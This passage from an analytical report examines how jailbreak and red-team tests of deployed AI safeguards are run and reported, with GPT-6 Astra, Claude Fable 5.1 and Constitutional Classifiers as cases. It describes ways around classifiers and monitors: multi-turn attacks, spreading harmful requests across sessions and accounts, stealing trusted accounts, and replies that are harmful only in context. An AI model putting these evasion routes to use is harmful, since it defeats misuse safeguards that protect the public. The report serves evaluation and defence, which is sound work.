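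Later tests on commercial models also show large differences between attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's comparison of single messages with conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rate rose from about 18 percent with single messages to about 73 percent in conversations. The rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11 and 16 percent. For more than half of the 15 models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

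However, conversations weren't always the stronger attack. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted conversations better than single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of any model in conversations, about 8 percent. A tester who used only conversations would have missed Nova 2 Lite's weakness to single messages. An attacker who responds to the target has more options, but a particular adaptive attack can still do worse than a static one.

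Human experts tend to succeed eventually. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports that the testers broke every system they tried, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. When testers always succeed, the useful results are how long they took and whether a less skilled attacker could have found the same method.

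The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a framework that rates how easy a jailbreak is to discover on a scale from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It separately rates how easy the jailbreak is to use, how much it helps an attacker and how many kinds of task it works on. The draft covers cyber misuse, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. A discovery rating would help a developer distinguish a bypass that took an expert 7 hours from one that a novice could find in an afternoon, but nobody can rate a bypass until someone has found it.

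### Choice of attack and scope of test

On the evidence so far, the choice of attacks matters at least as much as whether testers attack the components or the assembled system. Direct attacks on Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-safeguard system succeeded 10 percentage points more often than predicted from separate tests, though some of that gap may be search noise. Changing the attack on the guard model alone raised its failure rate by 16 points. Nasr and colleagues raised success rates from near zero to above 90 percent by changing the attacks, without assembling a system.

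The results of end-to-end tests depend just as heavily on which attacks are used. McKenzie and colleagues tried two attacks on their complete research pipeline, and the success rates were zero and 71 percent. The stronger attack worked because they had designed it around the whole pipeline, so the choice of attack isn't entirely separate from the choice between testing components and testing the whole system. Testers may need access to the assembled system to work out which attack to use on it.

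These comparisons probably exaggerate a little how much the attack matters. Nasr and colleagues chose defences whose original tests they considered weak, so a large change was likely. The evidence on scope comes mostly from two small models, and scope might have a larger effect in a commercial system whose safeguards interact more.

Better attacks also can't make up for a test that leaves out the attacker's route. In the earlier example, a partner's product offered a way around the main filters in 18 hours. Attacks on those filters would not reveal that route, however well testers adapted them. But testers who include the partner's product and try only last year's published attacks on it may still report that it is secure.

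## What developers and government institutes test in deployed systems

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with safeguards against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Before the release, it tested some of those safeguards separately and also attacked the model and its safeguards together. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, gives precise scores for some of the separate tests but much less detail about the combined ones.

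### Astra's refusal training

OpenAI tested Astra's refusal training without the filters that protect the product. One test used biology requests drawn from synthetic data, earlier red-teaming and real traffic. Another used fixed sets of attacks that other AI models had written against OpenAI's models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test of refusal training alone | GPT-5.6 Sol answers safely | GPT-6 Astra answers safely |
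|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests, mixed sources | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Severe biology requests, attack set | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber requests, attack set | 59.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training looks very good in the first row and nearly useless in the second, and both figures are correct. The attacks in the second row were designed to beat OpenAI's earlier models, so the company expected those models to score badly. This also means the gap between the two models probably exaggerates how much harder Astra is to attack, since someone attacking Astra would develop new methods against it.

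Half of each attack set came from an attacking model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. This is a useful check, but the published score combines both halves. If all of Astra's failures on the cyber set were in the unfamiliar half, it refused only 83 percent of those attacks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the system card, cites the 91.5 percent figure as evidence of robustness against cyber abuse. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 91.5 percent chance of being refused, Astra would have a 49 percent chance of refusing all of the first eight. OpenAI's other jailbreak test accounts for retries. Its attackers change their approach over several messages, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the allowed attempts.

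### Astra's monitor

The second safeguard is a two-stage monitor. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then blocks or allows the answer. For some high-risk uses, probes can also pause an answer for a separate check.

OpenAI tested the monitor on stored conversations, including borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its own investigations and synthetic examples. It calls the result the "end-to-end performance" of the two stages. This is still a component test as this report uses the term, because the conversations are fixed and nobody is trying to get help from Astra. But it is sensible to test the two stages together, because the reasoning model never receives conversations that the first stage misses, so its score alone would overstate how much the monitor catches.

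OpenAI also trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The two Claude judges in Yang's study missed many of the same actions, which shows why a developer would want this. However, the card's account of the safeguards doesn't include how often Astra's refusals and the monitor fail on the same attack, so readers can't tell how far OpenAI succeeded in making the failures independent.

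### Attacks on Astra with its safeguards

OpenAI used automated red-teaming to attack the model and its safeguards together, repeating known jailbreaks, systematically varying them and searching for new ones. The known cyber jailbreaks and their variants produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. But the search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them.

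One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. That counts only the computation used by the model under attack, so the whole search used more. The total doesn't show how much computation it took to find a bypass, because OpenAI doesn't report when the search found its first one. That could have happened after 500 GPU-hours or in the last hour.

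The automated attackers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which customers can't see. This should make bypasses easier to find than for an outsider. If OpenAI published the time to the first success, that figure would underestimate how long outside attackers using the same methods would need.

Four private companies also attacked the system, using a special testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A method had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much it reduced the model's ability to do the work. A method that got one harmful answer, or that worked but left the model much less capable, might therefore not count. The card doesn't list how many hours the companies spent, so it is hard to judge how much their failure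 shows.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, sent a fixed set of requests to a version of Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These scores are lower than those for refusal training alone in OpenAI's own biology test, even though the system SecureBio tested had more safeguards. Adding filters is unlikely to have made the model refuse less, so SecureBio must have used harder requests, a different standard for what to refuse, or both. A developer who compared the two results without checking for these differences might conclude that the safeguards undermine one another.

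### Accounts and trusted users

OpenAI's description of possible attacks on Astra covers much of what a test of one product leaves out. It includes attackers who split harmful work across sessions, accounts and products, and attackers who take over a trusted user's account. The published safeguard results don't include a figure for either kind of attack.

OpenAI offers vetted security workers a more permissive version of its safeguards, called Daybreak Blue. On a set of tasks that involve building a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4 percent with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. These are legitimate tasks for a defender, and Daybreak Blue users have to turn on stronger account security. But an attacker who wants this kind of help might find it easiest to steal or fraudulently obtain such an account. The identity check would then be the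 important component, and OpenAI publishes no test of it.

The account also affects which requests Astra refuses. If OpenAI considers an account risky, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most cyber requests with both harmless and harmful uses. A red team that starts with clean accounts will first face the ordinary setting. An attacker who keeps triggering alarms may be moved to the stricter one, and can perhaps return to the ordinary one by opening a new account. The attacker is then paying for more than access when replacing an account, as with Isak and Dressman's inventories. OpenAI doesn't report whether these measures, or its account bans, were active during the red-teaming.

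### Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, both with extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers alone on examples from each category of harmful use, and the classifiers caught essentially all of the examples. It also ran its tests of hacking skill and found that the classifiers consistently intervened. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reasons that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers no more help. It doesn't publish separate cyber results for Fable 5.1.

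This inference extends the result of a component test to the whole system. It is sound when people state their requests openly, as in the tests of hacking skill. When someone disguises a request, it holds only if the classifiers still recognise the request. Anthropic therefore also had internal and outside testers try to break the safeguards. It judges that breaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible, and reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity. That doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

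Some of the separate scores may also be too favourable because of the data behind them. To measure how the classifiers handle the search for software flaws, Anthropic sampled conversations that its monitoring probes had flagged, and had a language model label them. The first stage of the cyber safeguard is also a probe. If the two kinds of probe miss similar conversations, the harmful conversations that the safeguard would miss are also the least likely to be in the test.

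The same classifier decision can have different effects in different products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for the June release, a flagged request in the company's apps goes automatically to an Opus model, while one sent through the main programming interface is blocked unless the customer has set up a fallback. The classifier would get the same score in both places, but in the apps a tester looking for the easiest bypass would also have to attack the Opus model.

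The table covers the tests of the two newest models and OpenAI's 2025 work with the British institute. "Undisclosed" means that the system card's safeguards section doesn't give the information, and "not in summary" means that the card's executive summary doesn't.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested alone | Refusal training, misuse monitor | Cyber classifiers | Selected safeguards, with others off |
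| Data | Written attacks, past traffic, synthetic cases | Harmful examples, sampled traffic | Testers' own attacks |
| Model and safeguards attacked together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account bans active | Undisclosed | Not in summary | No |
| Testers and access | Automated attackers saw reasoning and policies; four companies saw which stage blocked them | Internal and outside testers | Government testers, with some safeguards switched off |
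| Effort | Over 200,000 GPU-hours; human hours undisclosed | Not in summary | Continuing programme, begun in May 2025 |
| Found | New jailbreaks from automated search; none from the companies that met the criteria | No critical-severity jailbreak | More than a dozen detailed reports |
| Fixed | Mitigations added; results of retesting undisclosed | Not in summary | Product, enforcement and classifier training |

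### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic models its cyber safeguard on an earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, whose published tests are among the most detailed from any developer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe writing rules in plain language about what the model may and may not discuss, using language models to generate examples from those rules, and training one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

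Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. It offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. However, this result applies to a system that Anthropic could not sell, because it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to run.

The team then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 synthetic attacks. Its classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

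In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited the public to get past it on eight questions. About 340 people spent an estimated total of 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor. Its main classifier examines each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A probe that needs little compute screens all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard also uses this arrangement.

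| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours on the prototype, about 3,700 on the public version | Over 1,700 hours |
| Most serious result | No universal jailbreak of the prototype, one of the public version | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points above the unprotected model | 0.05% |
| Added computation | 23.7% | About 1% |

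The hours in the first row are totals for everyone who took part, not the time needed for a bypass. The person who found the universal jailbreak of the public version spent at most a week on it, and perhaps much less.

The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak were also weaker evidence than they may seem. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. Finding one in 3,700 hours of later public testing is consistent with the earlier result, even if we ignore the changes that made the public version less strict. For the successor, finding one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours is compatible with rates from one per 300 hours to one per 67,000 hours.

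### A reply that looks harmless alone

The 2025 output classifier checked the model's reply without the user's question. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a weakness their new classifier was meant to correct, because some replies are harmful only in context. For example, a list of quantities could be part of a cake recipe or the answer to a question about a weapon.

A component test can easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose a tester collects 100 harmful replies, 10 of which are recognisably harmful only to someone who has seen the question. If the people labelling the test see only the replies, as the classifier does, they will label those 10 as harmless. A classifier that catches the other 90 then appears to have caught every harmful reply. Its true detection rate is 90 percent, and it drops to zero against an attacker who has learned to get replies like the 10 it missed.

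Labelling more replies wouldn't help, because labels based on the reply alone leave out the same information the classifier lacks. The tester has to label whole exchanges. A component test can then measure the weakness by giving the classifier only the reply and comparing its verdict with the label for the full exchange. But a developer may first need to attack the combined system to discover that the rest of the exchange matters.

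The new classifier only partly solves the problem. If someone spreads the harmful purpose over several conversations, as in the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the classifier again has only part of the information it needs. A test with labelled exchanges would then miss the weakness, just as a test with labelled replies did.

### Systems with both kinds of result

No developer appears to have published both separate scores for every safeguard in a commercial system and an end-to-end result from the same attackers. Some of these results are available for a few systems, and in those cases the separate score was a poor guide to how well the whole system resisted attack.

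Constitutional Classifiers comes closest to comparing one component with the whole system. The same synthetic attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 percent of the time against the model with its classifiers, so testing the refusal training by itself revealed little about the combined system. The 4.4 percent average also revealed little about what the public would find, because it could mean that every method works occasionally or that one method in 23 works every time. In the second case, an attacker would have a universal jailbreak.

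GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the opposite error. Its refusal training stopped only about a tenth of the severe biology attacks in OpenAI's set, which would suggest a much weaker product than the one FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI attacked the model through the public interface, where OpenAI's filters were running, and found no universal jailbreak. But the two organisations used different attacks, and OpenAI had chosen its set to defeat its own models. OpenAI could make a fair comparison by running its set through the public interface and recording which safeguard stopped each attack.

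A case from 2025 shows how people can misjudge a flaw when they consider protections one at a time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had been working with OpenAI for more than a year, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a copy of a statement by OpenAI, reports that the testers found two security flaws. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. But when the testers combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

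That was an attack on the product's users, not an attempt to get forbidden help, so it doesn't show how often misuse safeguards fail in this way. But even when everyone involved is an expert, they can be wrong to assume that another layer will stop an attack. A careful component test would have found the two flaws, but probably given them a low priority.

### Bug bounties

A bounty can keep an end-to-end test going after release, when the developer's red team has moved on to the next model. Anthropic paid a total of \$55,000 to the four people who got through its public test in 2025. It had offered \$20,000 for a universal jailbreak, so by Schechter's reasoning the cost of finding one was probably no more than that. The cost could be higher for someone with other motives, because the winner may have worked partly for fame or fun.

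The public test had fixed questions and lasted a week. Many bounties run longer but admit fewer people. According to *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, OpenAI's programme for the model accepted universal jailbreaks only from researchers it had selected, by invitation or application. Selection keeps dangerous answers away from strangers and spares the company from reading thousands of poor submissions. But if no selected researcher claims the reward, the company learns only about the effort those researchers would need to find a bypass. A talented outsider who didn't apply might find one with less effort.

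What testers look for also depends on how a bounty is designed. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives them no reason to report narrower methods, even if a few of those combined would be enough to get past the safeguards. If a bounty required testers to use a single account, they would have no reason to look for ways to divide the work across several.

People may also post a bypass publicly instead of selling it to the developer. Anthropic treats this as a separate threat, and its February 2026 risk report has a section on highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known, including evidence about how available they are and how the company deals with them. For a novice, such a jailbreak may well be the cheapest bypass, and the developer can find it by searching the forums where people post them.

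### Why the tests are partial

OpenAI tests Astra's refusals without the filters because it wants the model to behave acceptably by itself. Anthropic switches safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do, since an attacker who got past them would have access to those abilities.

Secrecy is another reason, at least for publishing only part of the results. The public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, though it shared them with some trusted outsiders. It would be hard to object to withholding a working jailbreak, but the argument is much weaker for withholding the number of hours that testers spent, or whether account bans were on. An attacker would gain little from knowing that four companies worked for 200 hours rather than 2,000,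 while a reader can't interpret the companies' failure without that number.

OpenAI's outside testers learned which stage had stopped them, so they could investigate weak points more systematically than a customer could. This makes testers more likely to find a bypass in the time they have. But the testing interface skips the ordinary sign-up process, and perhaps some enforcement, so they may never look for routes that begin there. Unless the developer can pay for both, it has to choose between testers who see more of the filters and testers who see more of the product.

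As Davies reported, the British institute's testers already need hours instead of minutes to break some models. If that time keeps rising, a team with the same few weeks before each release will complete fewer successful attacks and be less likely to find a second, cheaper one. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards. A test before launch therefore covers a stricter system than the one customers will use a few months later, and the looser system goes untested unless the developer attacks it again each time it loosens a classifier.

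Critics mostly complain that nobody can compare the results. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* contrasts Anthropic's campaigns of 200 attempts with OpenAI's measures, and argues that both are valid but neither is enough for a business choosing a model. The newer documents have the same problem. Astra's card gives the share of attacks refused and Fable 5.1's gives the share of harmful examples flagged, and a reader can't convert either into the hours or accounts an attacker would need. In commentary on GPT-5.5, thezvi suggests that every laboratory should run every test that any of them runs. This would allow comparisons, but if all the tests start from a single clean account on the main product, every laboratory would miss the same routes past the safeguards.

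OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. A shared rating would clarify what terms like "critical severity" and "met our criteria" mean, but it would describe only the bypasses that testers found. To judge what testers may have missed, readers would still need to know who tested the system, for how long, with what access, and with which safeguards on.
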